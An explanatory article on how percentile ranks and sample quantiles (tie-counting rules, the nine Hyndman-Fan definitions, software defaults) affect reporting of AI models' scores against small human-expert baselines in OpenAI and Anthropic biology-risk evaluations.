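# Reporting percentile scores on small AI safety evaluations: percentile-rank conventions and the Hyndman-Fan quantile definitions

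## What a percentile means in a safety evaluation

A percentile shows where a score falls within a group of scores. A pupil at the 80th percentile of a year group did better than about 80 percent of it, and the 80th percentile score separates the top fifth from everyone else. AI developers use percentiles in safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities. The developer gives the same hard questions to human experts and to the model. It then reports the model's percentile rank among the experts, or it picks a percentile of the experts' scores as a warning threshold and checks whether the model has passed it.

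Experts are expensive and few, so the groups that models are compared with are small. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on comparisons with 12, 19, 36 and 57 people. With only twelve scores, sensible definitions of the 80th percentile can differ by several points, whereas with ten thousand they give nearly the same number. A difference of several points is enough to change whether a model counts as above the 80th percentile.

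### Two evaluations that use percentiles

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a public report on the safety testing of a model released that April, describes TroubleshootingBench, a test of whether a model can find and fix the mistake in a laboratory procedure that went wrong. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out protocols they had used in their own labs. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to alter several steps. They wrote three questions for each protocol, introducing a subtle error in execution, such as poor homogenization, and describing the failed result. After independent review, OpenAI had 52 protocols and 156 short-answer questions.

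Twelve independent PhD experts then took the test. OpenAI adopted the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4 percent correct, as an "indicative threshold" for models. A score above it is one piece of evidence for treating a model as High in biology. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat.

OpenAI does not give the formula for the 80th percentile, the twelve scores or an interval around the 36.4 percent. It also does not state how long the experts had, whether each of them answered all 156 questions, or how many times the model took the test. No whole number of correct answers out of 156 gives 36.4 percent, since 56 gives 35.9 percent and 57 gives 36.5. The figure may fall between two experts' scores, as several quantile formulas allow, the experts may have worked on only part of the set, or the graders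 may have given partial credit. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right, and the threshold would mean something different under each.

GPT-5.5's result appears only in a chart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives numbers for a later model. Astra answered 48.44 percent correctly, or 63.46 percent if every refusal counts as a right answer, which OpenAI treats as a conservative upper bound. Both figures are above the threshold. OpenAI added that the benchmark may be approaching saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to tell them apart, and that it was considering retiring it. TroubleshootingBench still had its own section in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October 30. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, also has a section on tests for the High level in biology, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz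 noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that results on the High-level tests had fallen slightly.

Anthropic's comparison involves more people and a longer task. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an RNA design challenge run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The participant receives a dataset of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment, and must predict the scores of further sequences and design new sequences that score as high as possible. Because the sequences and objectives are unpublished, Anthropic is confident that they were not in any model's training data.

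Dyno has given the challenge to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic describes them as coming from the leading edge of the American labor market for machine learning in biology, and once calls them candidates, which suggests a hiring test. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model made eight attempts, with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Dyno graded people and models by the same rubric. The prediction score is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely. The design score is the true function of the best sequence proposed.

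A model passes Anthropic's lower benchmark if its mean score exceeds the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the higher one if its mean exceeds the top participant's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both prediction and design. On prediction it also exceeded the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the top participant, but the higher benchmark requires the mean of all eight to do so. Anthropic concluded that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on tasks of this kind. That wording fits the prediction result, which puts the model among the top six or so, better than the design result, for which Anthropic reports only a pass at the 75th percentile.

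Anthropic gives more detail than OpenAI about time limits and the number of attempts but, like OpenAI, omits the percentile formula, the individual human scores and any interval around the benchmark. The model's score is a mean over eight attempts, while each person seems to have had only one. Averaging removes much of the luck from the model's score but not from the human scores, so the top human score probably reflects both skill and luck. A model whose typical attempt equals the best person's typical attempt could therefore still fall short of the higher benchmark.

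Neither company bases its conclusion on the percentile alone. Anthropic calls the RNA test a necessary but insufficient early indicator of the ability to design novel biological sequences. It judged from wider evidence that Mythos 5.1 had not reached its threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic had given the same task to an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and has kept the benchmarks on the original two scores for consistency with earlier cards, although it has found other scores that better distinguish recent models.

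OpenAI has changed how it labels some human baselines without changing their values. One of its other tests, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, has 108 questions on published lab protocols and a baseline from 19 scientists. In April OpenAI called their 54 percent the "consensus expert baseline", and in September it called the same 54 percent the 80th percentile of expert performance. For a different test in the September card, OpenAI explains a consensus baseline as the score that results from taking the experts' most common response to each question. That score comes from the group's combined answers, while the 80th percentile is the score of an individual about fourth from the top of 19. The two could be equal, but their definitions don't require it. OpenAI also described the human baseline of 22.1 percent on a virology test as the median expert's score in April and the experts' mean score in September.

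### Percentile ranks and sample quantiles

The reference sample is the set of *n* people, or other models, whose scores are used for comparison. The *k*-th smallest score in the sample is the *k*-th order statistic, written x(k), so x(1) is the lowest score and x(n) is the highest.

A small invented sample makes the terms concrete. Suppose twelve experts take a test and get these percentages right:

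10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 25, 30, 30, 30, 40, 55, 65

These scores are invented and are not a guess at OpenAI's. x(1) is 10, x(9) is 30, x(10) is 40 and x(12) is 65. The mean is 30.4 and the median, halfway between x(6) and x(7), is 27.5. Two strong experts raise the mean without changing the median, so it matters whether a baseline is the mean or the median.

The percentile rank of a score is the percentage of the reference sample that scored lower, with ties handled by a stated rule. A model that gets 45 percent right scores higher than ten of the twelve experts, so its percentile rank is 100 × 10/12, or 83.3. Calculating a sample quantile goes the other way, from a chosen percentage to the score that marks that percentage of the reference sample. The 80th percentile score, for example, is the sample quantile at 80 percent.

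In a large population with smoothly spread scores, finding a percentile rank and finding a quantile are inverse operations. Let F(x) be the proportion of the population that scores below x. The percentile rank of x is 100 × F(x), and the quantile at proportion p is the score x for which F(x) = p. In a sample of twelve experts, F is a step function. It stays constant between one expert's score and the next, and rises by a twelfth just past each score, or by more where several experts share a score.

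Very different scores can have the same percentile rank because the rank stays level between one expert's score and the next. In the invented sample, raising a model's score by two points, from 39 to 41 percent, raises its rank from 75 to 83.3 because the model now beats a tenth expert. Raising the score another thirteen points, to 54 percent, leaves the rank at 83.3.

Astra scored 48.44 percent, twelve points above OpenAI's threshold, but that margin doesn't show how many experts it beat without the experts' individual scores. If the next expert above the threshold scored 50 percent, Astra beat exactly as many experts as a model scoring 37 percent would have.

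The jumps between percentile ranks also make it hard to find the score at a given percentile. In the invented sample, nine experts out of twelve are 75 percent and ten are 83.3 percent, so no score has a percentile rank of 80. Eighty percent of twelve is 9.6, which is not a whole number of experts, so statisticians need a rule for choosing the 80th percentile score. Rob Hyndman and Yanan Fan catalogued nine such formulas in 1996.

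Converting a percentage to a score and back may therefore give a different percentage. The default formula in R, a widely used statistics language, puts the 80th percentile score of the invented sample at 38 percent, between the ninth expert's 30 and the tenth expert's 40. A model that scores 39 percent is above that threshold but has beaten only nine of the twelve experts, so its percentile rank is 75. Calling the model "above the 80th percentile" is therefore correct only if the phrase refers to the threshold rather than the model's rank.

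### Three uses of a percentile

Some evaluators rank a model among people. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, found that a late test version of the model outscored every human expert on its question-and-answer biology tests. That is a percentile rank of 100. The rank is hard to interpret without the size of the reference sample. A model that beats all 12 people in a sample and a model that beats all 57 both get 100, but the second result is much better evidence that the model would beat another expert.

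Others set a threshold from people's scores, as OpenAI does with TroubleshootingBench and Anthropic with RNA design. The developer reduces the experts' results to a fixed number, called a percentile threshold here, and compares one model after another with it. The 36.4 percent threshold was the same in September as in April. An advantage of this method is that a developer can choose the threshold before seeing the model's score. Its weakness is that it gives only a yes or a no. A difference of half a point doesn't affect the result when the score is far from the threshold, but it can change the result when the score is close, and so can the choice of quantile formula.

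The remaining use of a percentile is to describe a model's own responses, without any human scores. For example, a tester might give a model 60 prompts, have graders score each response for harm from 0 to 100, and report the 95th percentile of those scores. Each observation is then the response to one item, meaning one question or task in the test set. Since 95 percent of 60 is 57, only about three responses score above the reported number. The percentile therefore describes the model's more harmful responses, which an average over 60 mostly harmless responses would hide. But readers need to know what the 60 prompts represent. Somebody wrote them, possibly in batches of near copies, so the 95th percentile of harm on this test is not the 95th percentile of harm in ordinary use.

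Quantiles can also be taken over runs, where a run is one attempt by a model at an item or a whole test. When Anthropic notes that one of eight attempts beat the top participant, it compares the highest order statistic of the runs, x(8), with the highest order statistic of the people, x(57). The best score tends to rise with the number of attempts, even when the model stays the same. For some dangers the best attempt is the right measure, because a malicious user can try repeatedly and keep what works, provided that the user can recognize success. But the best score measures something different from the mean, and a reader needs to know the number of runs to interpret it.

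### How much one person weighs

Each member of a reference sample of *n* people accounts for 100/*n* percentile points, which is 8.3 points in a sample of 12 and 1.75 in a sample of 57. In the invented example, the model scored 45 percent and beat ten of the 12 experts, so its percentile rank was 83.3. If the expert who scored 40 percent had scored 46 on a better day, the model would have beaten only nine experts, and its rank would have been 75 even though its own score was the same.

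| Evaluation | People | Percentile points per person | Mark taken from the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench (OpenAI) | 12 | 8.3 | 80th percentile: 36.4% correct |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (OpenAI) | 19 | 5.3 | 80th percentile: 54% correct |
| Virology troubleshooting (OpenAI) | 36 | 2.8 | 78th percentile: 30.8% correct, rounded to 31% and used as the 80th |
| RNA design (Anthropic) | 57 | 1.75 | 75th percentile, and the top participant |

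These steps reflect only the coarseness of the scale. A different twelve experts would have had different scores, and this sampling error (the gap between a sample's value and the population's) can be far larger than one step.

The virology threshold shows how coarse percentiles are in a small sample. SecureBio, which supplies the questions, tested 36 virologists and reported a score of 30.8 percent at the 78th percentile, probably because 28 out of 36 is 77.8 percent. OpenAI wanted the 80th percentile and rounded the score up to 31 percent as an estimate of it. The adjustment made no difference to Astra's result, since the model scored 55.78 percent. The move from the 78th to the 80th percentile was also smaller than one virologist's share of the sample. With twelve experts, the two people on either side of the 80th percentile are at 75 and 83.3, and in the invented sample they scored 30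 and 40.

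## Ranking a model's score among human scores

The model that gets 45 percent right on the invented test has a percentile rank of 83.3 under any rule for ties, because no expert has the same score. A model that gets 30 percent right scores higher than six experts, lower than three and the same as three. Its rank could reasonably be 50, 62.5 or 75, depending on whether the evaluator counts none, half or all of the tied experts as below it.

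### Three rules for counting ties

Let *m* be the number of people who scored below the model, *k* the number who tied with it and *N* the number of people in the reference sample. The strict rule gives no credit for ties, so the rank is m/N. The inclusive rule counts every tie in full, so the rank is (m + k)/N. The mid-rank rule counts each tie as half, so the rank is (m + 0.5k)/N. Multiplying by 100 turns each into a percentage. For the model at 30 percent, *m* is 6, *k* is 3 and *N* is 12, so the strict rank is 50, the inclusive rank 75 and the mid-rank 62.5.

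All three are cases of (m + ωk)/N, where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each tie. A 2024 paper on *csranks*, an R package for ranking populations, uses a similar parameter and notes that a value of 1, the inclusive rule, is popular in applied work.

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare a patient with a normative sample, a group of people tested to show which scores are usual. Suppose 100 people take a short test, and 12 score below 8 and 16 score exactly 8. A patient who scores 8 is at the 12th, 20th or 28th percentile, depending on whether none, half or all of the tied scores are counted. If 55 people score below 11 and 30 score exactly 11, a score of 11 is at the 55th, 70th or 85th percentile.

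| Rule | Formula | Twelve experts, score of 30% | Invented 100 people, score of 8 | Invented 100 people, score of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | m/N | 50 | 12 | 55 |
| Mid-rank | (m + 0.5k)/N | 62.5 | 20 | 70 |
| Inclusive | (m + k)/N | 75 | 28 | 85 |

The gap between the strict and inclusive ranks is k/N, the share of the sample with the same score as the model. Testing more people doesn't close it. If the model scores 11 and 30 percent of the population would too, about 30 percent of any large sample will tie with the model, and the gap will stay near 30 percentage points. A finer scale, such as one with more questions or partial credit, would narrow the gap.

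Test publishers don't always keep to one rule. Pearson's primer for clinicians, *Standardized Clinical Assessment for Practitioners* (2023), defines a percentile rank as the percentage of people who got that score or a lower one, which is the inclusive rule. On the next page, it describes a client at the 16th percentile as doing better than only 16 percent of peers, which is the strict rule. The two rules agree on the smooth normal curve in the primer's example, because exact ties have no weight there. For a score of 11 in the 100-person example, they differ by 30 points.

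### Arguments for and against the mid-rank rule

The main argument for the mid-rank rule is that a test score is a coarse measure of an ability that varies continuously. *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator*, which treats the mid-rank formula as the standard method, describes scores this way. A raw score of 7 stands for some real value between 6.5 and 7.5, and extra questions could in principle separate the people who all scored 7. Some would then fall below the patient being ranked and some above. Without the extra questions, the natural guess is that half would fall below.

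The same reasoning applies to most tests of a model's knowledge. Two experts who each answer 57 of 156 troubleshooting questions correctly are unlikely to be equally good at troubleshooting, and a longer test would probably give them different scores. But for any one tie, counting half of the tied experts as below the model is only a guess. The model that scored 30 percent may be better or worse than all three experts who got the same score.

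*Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013), which compares ways to rank scientific papers by how often others cite them, gives two more reasons for using the midpoint: it keeps the average percentile at 50, and it treats the top and bottom of the distribution alike. The twelve experts' scores show both properties. If an evaluator ranks each expert within the whole sample, the ranks average 42.4 under the strict rule, 57.6 under the inclusive rule and exactly 50 under the mid-rank rule. Readers tend to take an average rank of 50 as typical performance, and when there are ties, this reading is correct only under the mid-rank rule.

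Suppose the evaluator counts errors instead of correct answers. The model that got 30 percent correct now scores 70 percent wrong, and three experts made fewer errors. Its mid-ranks are 37.5 on errors and 62.5 on correct answers, which add up to 100. Its strict ranks are 25 on errors and 50 on correct answers, and its inclusive ranks are 50 and 75. Neither of these pairs adds up to 100, so under either rule the model's standing depends on whether the evaluator counts errors or correct answers.

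That argument does not apply when the quantity of interest is itself discrete. In *An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact*, Bornmann and Williams (2020) reject the mid-rank rule for citation counts. In their invented set of 21 papers, four (19 percent) have no citations, but the mid-rank rule gives those four a percentile of 9.52. A reader who takes a percentile to mean the share of papers at or below a given count would conclude that only about a tenth were uncited. The uncited papers are exactly tied, so there is no reason to count half of them as lower. Bornmann and Williams instead recommend two cumulative percentages, which are equivalent to the strict and inclusive rules. They find that misinterpretation is most serious in sets of fewer than 100, and all the human samples that OpenAI and Anthropic used are smaller than that.

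Some safety measures are also counts that matter for their own sake. In one test, a model designs DNA fragments for ten pathogens, and Anthropic counts the pathogens for which the fragments meet all five grading criteria. Mythos 5.1 scored one. Anthropic reports no human scores for this test. If it did, and the concern were the number of working designs rather than the skill behind them, a person who also scored one would match the model on what matters.

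*Percentile rank scores are congruous indicators of relative performance, or aren't they?* (2011) uses a definition that amounts to the inclusive rule, which appeals to citation analysts because the best performer in a set always gets the highest possible score. The mid-rank rule would give the best of twelve papers only 95.8. This difference matters less for a model from outside the sample, since a model that beats all twelve experts has no ties and gets 100 under every rule.

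*Accounting for the Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Percentile Ranks* (2012), a letter to a journal, relays an objection from Loet Leydesdorff and Lutz Bornmann that inclusive counting pushes ranks upward too easily and can greatly overrate uncited papers. The same objection applies to very hard safety tests. If five of twelve experts score zero on a task and the model also scores zero, the model's inclusive rank is 41.7, its mid-rank is 20.8, and its strict rank is 0.

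For a test of knowledge or skill, the mid-rank rule gives the most sensible single estimate of where the model's ability lies, but the wording has to match the rule. The model that scored 30 percent has a mid-rank percentile of 62.5 but beat only half of the experts, so it is false to write that it "beat 62.5 percent of the experts."

### Whether the model belongs in the sample

The three formulas leave the model out of *N*. Citation analysts usually can't leave out the paper they are ranking, because it is part of the set. The 2012 letter describes the top paper in a set of eight. That paper outranks seven of the eight, or 87.5 percent, and counting the paper itself raises the figure to 100. The letter uses the midpoint, 93.75. A model that outscored all eight people in a group would get 100, because the model is not part of the group.

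An evaluator could add the model to the sample of twelve humans, making a group of thirteen. If no human ties with the model, the share of the group at or below the model's score, counting the model itself, is (m + 1)/(N + 1). For the model, which scored 45 percent, that is 11/13, or 84.6 percent, compared with 10/12, or 83.3 percent, without the model in the sample.

The two figures are close, but they measure different things. The fraction m/N is the share of these particular people whose scores the model beat. If they are a fair sample of experts, it also estimates that share among all such experts. The fraction (m + 1)/(N + 1) describes the model's position when it is counted as a member of the group, which makes most sense if the evaluator is testing the hypothesis that the model performs like one more expert.

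*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why such a test needs to add one to both the count and the number of shuffles. Genomics researchers often check a result by randomly shuffling their sample labels many times and counting how many shuffles produce a result at least as extreme as the real one. If none of 1,000 shuffles does, dividing by 1,000 gives a p-value of zero, as if chance could never have produced the result. Phipson and Smyth trace the mistake to treating the shuffles as a way to estimate a tail probability. Chance could also have produced the real arrangement, so the researcher should count it too, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001.

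For a model, the corresponding hypothesis is that its score is exchangeable with the experts' scores, meaning that reordering the thirteen scores would not change their joint probability. Without ties, the model is then equally likely to finish in any of the thirteen places, so its chance of finishing first is 1 in 13, or 7.7 percent. Against 57 people, the chance is 1 in 58, or 1.7 percent. The model at 45 percent finished third of thirteen. Under this hypothesis, the chance of finishing third or better is 3 in 13, or 23 percent.

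Those percentages measure how surprising the model's place would be if it were an ordinary member of the group, not how many experts could beat it. Few evaluators believe beforehand that a model is like any other virologist, and most want to know what share of virologists it outscores. For that, the evaluator should leave the model out of the sample and use m/N, or the mid-rank formula if there are ties.

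A human sample should also exclude other models. Suppose an evaluator adds five earlier models to the twelve experts, and all five scored above 45 percent. A new model at 45 percent beats ten of the seventeen, so its rank falls from 83.3 to 58.8 even though no expert's score has changed. The rank would keep changing as the developer tested more models.

### What common software computes

The percentileofscore function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has four settings. Three of them, "strict", "weak" and "mean", correspond to the strict, inclusive and mid-rank rules. The default, "rank", averages the places that tied scores occupy in the ordered list. The experts who scored 30 occupy places 7, 8 and 9, which average 8, so a score of 30 gets 8/12, or 66.7 percent. If m of N people score below the model and at least one person ties with it, the rule gives (m + (k + 1)/2)/N,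 where k is the number of ties. This rule suits a score already in the list. For a model outside the list that ties with someone, the result is higher than the mid-rank by half of one person's share, or 1/(2N).

Users could easily miss this because, according to the documentation, a result of 80 percent means that 80 percent of the scores are below the given one. That describes the strict rule, not the default. In the first example, the score 3 is ranked against the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The result is 75, with a note that three-quarters of the values lie below the score. Only half of them do, and the default reaches 75 by counting the 3 itself. The right definition was not obvious to SciPy's developers either. In a 2008 mailing-list thread titled *percentileofscore*, one of them tried five definitions on lists with no match for the score, one match or several.

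Microsoft Excel has two percentile-rank functions, and neither follows any of the three rules when the list contains only the experts' scores. In the example in Microsoft's *PERCENTRANK.INC function*, three of ten numbers are smaller than 2 and six are larger, so the result for 2 is 3/9, or 0.333. For an untied score, this is m/(N − 1), the share of the other scores in the list that are lower. Microsoft's *PERCENTRANK.EXC function* gives no formula, but its examples fit (m + 1)/(N + 1). In one, six of nine numbers are below 7, and the result for 7 is 0.7. Another implies that tied numbers take the lowest place in their group.

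| Function and setting | Model at 30% | Model at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy, "strict" | 50 | 83.3 |
| SciPy, "mean" | 62.5 | 83.3 |
| SciPy, "rank" (default) | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| SciPy, "weak" | 75 | 83.3 |
| PERCENTRANK.INC | 54.5 | 84.8 |
| PERCENTRANK.EXC | 53.8 | 79.5 |

Microsoft does not explain how PERCENTRANK.INC treats ties, and the 54.5 assumes that it also gives them the lowest place.

The Excel functions differ from SciPy even at 45 percent, where no expert ties with the model. When a score is not in the list, they interpolate between its neighbors, here the experts at 40 and 55. PERCENTRANK.INC ranks the model above 80, but PERCENTRANK.EXC does not. Because of interpolation, raising the model's score from 45 to 54 percent also raises its PERCENTRANK.INC rank from 84.8 to 90.3, even though it beats the same ten experts. These percentages are therefore not shares of experts beaten.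 To get that share, a spreadsheet user can add the model's own score to the list. PERCENTRANK.INC then divides by 12, and the model at 45 percent gets 10/12.

### Several runs against one attempt

So far the model has had a single score, but in the RNA design challenge Anthropic compares the mean of eight model runs with human scores that apparently each come from one attempt. An evaluator with several runs can rank the mean score, or rank each run and average the ranks, which usually gives a different result.

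Suppose a model takes the invented test four times and scores 25, 30, 45 and 60 percent. The mean is 40. Nine of the 12 experts scored below 40 and one scored exactly 40, so the mean's mid-rank is 9.5/12, or 79.2 percent. The four runs have mid-ranks of 41.7, 62.5, 83.3 and 91.7, which average 69.8. The treatment of ties does not cause this gap, since there is also a gap under the strict rule (75 for the mean and 64.6 for the average rank) and the inclusive rule (83.3 and 75).

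The rank of the mean score can differ from the mean of the ranks because the same gain in score can change a model's rank by different amounts. Nine of the twelve experts scored between 10 and 30 percent, where a few points can move a model past several people. Above 40 percent the experts' scores are far apart, so the run at 60 raises the mean a lot but outscores only one more expert than the run at 45. At the lower end of the scale, the mean of the ranks can be the higher of the two. Runs of 10, 15, 20 and 35 have a mean score of 20, which has a percentile rank of 25, while the four runs' percentile ranks average 29.2.

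Ranking the mean shows where the model's average performance would stand among the experts' individual scores. Averaging the ranks gives the probability that a randomly chosen run scores higher than a randomly chosen expert, with a tie counted as half. The four runs and twelve experts make 48 pairs. The model's run scores higher in 31, ties in 5 and scores lower in 12, so its share is 33.5/48, the same 69.8 percent. This share is the Mann-Whitney statistic divided by the number of pairs. The average rank is more useful to a developer concerned about what a user gets from one attempt, while the rank of the mean is more useful for comparing the general level of two models.

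Neither figure compares the model's ability with the experts' abilities, because each expert's score includes the luck of one attempt. The following example assumes that experts' abilities follow a normal curve and that luck in a single attempt varies as much as ability does. A model whose long-run average is one standard deviation of ability above the average expert is more able than 84 percent of experts. But the experts' single scores spread more widely than their abilities by a factor of √2, so the model's long-run average beats only 76 percent of those scores, just enough to pass a benchmark at the 75th percentile. If the model's own runs vary as much as an expert's attempts, one run beats one expert's attempt 72 percent of the time. By contrast, a model below the average expert ranks higher than its ability warrants.

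Organizers of biomedical image analysis competitions choose between the same two orders of calculation, which *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* calls aggregate-then-rank and rank-then-aggregate. Teams submit algorithms, for example to outline organs in scans, and the organizers score each one on many test cases. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, applied both orders to the 2015 competitions in outlining structures and found that changing the aggregation method could move almost every team to a different place. When they redrew the test cases at random many times, the winner kept first place more often if they averaged the scores before ranking. In their wider survey of 150 competitions, organizers had stated how they computed the ranks for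 only 36 percent of the tasks.

The result gives some support to Anthropic's choice to rank the mean, though the settings differ. The competitions average over test cases and rank algorithms against one another, whereas Anthropic averages over runs and compares the mean with a fixed group of people. Outsiders can't calculate the average rank for the RNA challenge without the individual human scores, and Anthropic's chart of the runs omits every run that scored below the human median.

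## Setting a threshold with the nine Hyndman-Fan definitions

The 80th percentile score of the twelve invented experts ranges from 36 to 46 percent correct, depending on the formula. A model that gets 42 percent right exceeds the threshold under six of Hyndman and Fan's nine definitions. Common statistics software offers most or all of the nine, and people who accept a package's default often don't know which one they are using.

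### The formula they share

Every definition turns the chosen proportion *p* into a position in the sorted list of scores. The simplest position is np, the sample size times the proportion. With twelve experts and p = 0.8, that is 9.6, between the ninth expert's 30 and the tenth expert's 40. If *j* is the whole-number part of the position, the sample quantile is

Q(p) = (1 − g)x(j) + g x(j+1)

where *g* is a weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 0 gives the lower expert's score, a weight of 1 gives the higher expert's score, and a weight of 0.5 gives the score halfway between them. The definitions differ in the position they start from and in how they get *g* from its fractional part.

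The calculation uses only two neighboring scores. If the weakest expert had scored 0 instead of 10, or the strongest 95 instead of 65, none of the nine thresholds at the 80th percentile would change.

| Type | Position in the sorted sample | Position at p = 0.8 | 80th percentile score | Percentage assigned to the tenth expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | np, rounded up | 10 | 40 | – |
| 2 | np, rounded up; average of two scores if np is whole | 10 | 40 | – |
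| 3 | np, rounded to the nearest whole number | 10 | 40 | – |
| 4 | np | 9.6 | 36 | 83.3 |
| 5 | np + 0.5 | 10.1 | 41.5 | 79.2 |
| 6 | (n + 1)p | 10.4 | 46 | 76.9 |
| 7 | (n − 1)p + 1 | 9.8 | 38 | 81.8 |
| 8 | (n + 1/3)p + 1/3 | 10.2 | 43 | 78.4 |
| 9 | (n + 1/4)p + 3/8 | 10.175 | 42.6 | 78.6 |

### Three definitions that round

Type 1 gives the lowest sample score with at least a proportion *p* of the sample at or below it. It rounds 9.6 up to 10 and gives the tenth expert's score, 40.

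Type 2 gives the same answer as type 1 unless np is a whole number. At the 75th percentile np is exactly 9, so type 1 gives the ninth expert's score of 30, while type 2 averages the ninth and tenth scores and gives 35. People average two scores in the same way at the 50th percentile when they take the median of an even number of scores.

Type 3 rounds np to the nearest whole number instead of rounding up, and chooses the even number when two are equally near. It agrees with types 1 and 2 at the 80th percentile but not at the 78th, where np is 9.36, so type 3 gives the ninth expert's 30 and types 1 and 2 give the tenth expert's 40.

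A threshold that equals a real person's score is easy to explain, and readers can sometimes tell from a published threshold that none of these three types produced it. TroubleshootingBench's 36.4 percent threshold lies between two possible scores, so none of the three can have produced it unless OpenAI's experts answered only part of the benchmark or received partial credit. Type 7 would produce it if the ninth and tenth experts had got 56 and 57 questions right.

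The drawback of rounding is that the threshold jumps. Under type 1, moving from the 75th to the 76th percentile raises the threshold in the invented sample from 30 to 40, where it stays until the 83rd.

Langford (2006), in *Quartiles in Elementary Statistics*, nevertheless prefers type 2, at least for teaching. He asks for a number with at least a proportion *p* of the data at or below it and at least 1 − *p* at or above it, taking the midpoint if an interval of numbers qualifies. In the invented sample, 40 meets both conditions because ten of the twelve experts scored 40 or less and three scored 40 or more. Type 7's 38 fails the first condition, since only 75 percent of the experts scored 38 or less, and type 6's 46 fails the second, since only two experts (16.7 percent) scored 46 or more.

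Langford's argument is convincing if the threshold describes only these twelve people. Most of the interpolating definitions are instead meant to estimate the 80th percentile of a larger population from which the twelve came.

### Six definitions that interpolate

Types 4 to 9 use the fractional part of the position as the weight *g*. Type 6, for instance, puts the 80th percentile at position 10.4, so its value is 46, four-tenths of the way from the tenth expert's 40 to the eleventh expert's 55.

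The same calculation can use percentages instead of positions. Each type assigns a percentage to every expert and interpolates linearly between neighboring experts' scores. Type 6 places the tenth expert at 76.9 percent and the eleventh at 84.6, so its 80th-percentile threshold is four-tenths of the way from the tenth expert's score to the eleventh's. The last column of the table therefore explains most of the disagreement. Types 4 and 7 place the tenth expert above 80 percent, so their thresholds are below that expert's score of 40. The other four types place the tenth expert below 80 percent, so their thresholds are above 40.

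Those percentages come from treating the twelve as a random sample from a large population of experts whose scores vary continuously. The share of that population scoring below the tenth of the twelve is unknown and would differ from sample to sample, but its distribution is known. For the k-th order statistic of a sample of n, the share follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and n + 1 − k, whatever the shape of the population's scores. For the tenth of twelve, this distribution is skewed, so its mean (76.9 percent), median (78.3 percent) and mode (81.8 percent) differ.

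Type 6 uses the mean, k/(n + 1). Type 7 uses the mode, (k − 1)/(n − 1). Type 8 uses (k − 1/3)/(n + 1/3), a close approximation to the median, which has no simple formula. The R Project's *Sample Quantiles*, the documentation for R's quantile function, describes type 8 estimates as approximately median-unbiased for any distribution, meaning that an estimate is about as likely to be above the population's true quantile as below it.

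Type 9 is based on the scores rather than the percentages. If the population follows a normal curve and an evaluator averages the tenth-lowest score over many samples of twelve, the average falls at about the 78.6th percentile of the population. The constants 3/8 and 1/4 give approximately this value. They are less suitable for a hard test on which most experts score low and a few score high, as in the invented sample.

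Types 4 and 5 are based on the steps in the sample's own cumulative distribution, not on the beta distribution. Type 4 joins the tops of the steps, so the tenth of twelve scores gets 10/12. Type 5 joins their midpoints, so the tenth gets 9.5/12, the same as under the mid-rank rule. According to Langford, the engineer Allen Hazen proposed type 5 in 1914, and hydrologists still like it.

Type 7 treats the lowest score as the 0th percentile and the highest as the 100th, and places the others at evenly spaced percentiles between them. This is reasonable for describing the twelve experts themselves, but odd as an estimate for a population, since it implies that no expert anywhere would beat the best of the twelve.

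Linear interpolation between scores is also a convention. Type 8 gives 43 because it goes two-tenths of the way from 40 to 55. If an evaluator applied the same rule to the logarithms of the scores and converted back, the result would be 42.6. Only rules that always return an observed score, such as types 1 and 3, are unaffected by this choice of scale.

### What software computes by default

According to the R Project, the default is type 7 in R, type 2 in SAS, and type 6 in Minitab and SPSS. In Excel, PERCENTILE.INC and the older PERCENTILE compute type 7, while PERCENTILE.EXC computes type 6. In Python, the NumPy library defaults to type 7, while the standard library's statistics module defaults to type 6.

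| Software | Default type | 80th percentile of the twelve experts | Model at 39% | Model at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 7 | 38 | above | above |
| NumPy | 7 | 38 | above | above |
| Excel, PERCENTILE.INC | 7 | 38 | above | above |
| SAS | 2 | 40 | below | above |
| Python, statistics module | 6 | 46 | below | below |
| SPSS | 6 | 46 | below | below |
| Minitab | 6 | 46 | below | below |
| Excel, PERCENTILE.EXC | 6 | 46 | below | below |

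The first four rows give one result for the model at 42 percent, and the last four give the opposite result. Two colleagues who both use Excel, or both use Python, could reach opposite conclusions from the same file. R and SAS give the same result for that model but different results for one that scores 39 percent.

Descriptions of the defaults are not always reliable. The R Project's page gives type 3 as the SAS default until about 2010, but Langford, writing in 2006 and citing a SAS manual from 1990, gives type 2. A summary on the website Technology Tales reverses the type 2 rule, taking the average when np is not a whole number. A program written from that description would give 35 for the twelve experts, lower than any of the nine definitions. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by running the software on a small sample with a known answer.

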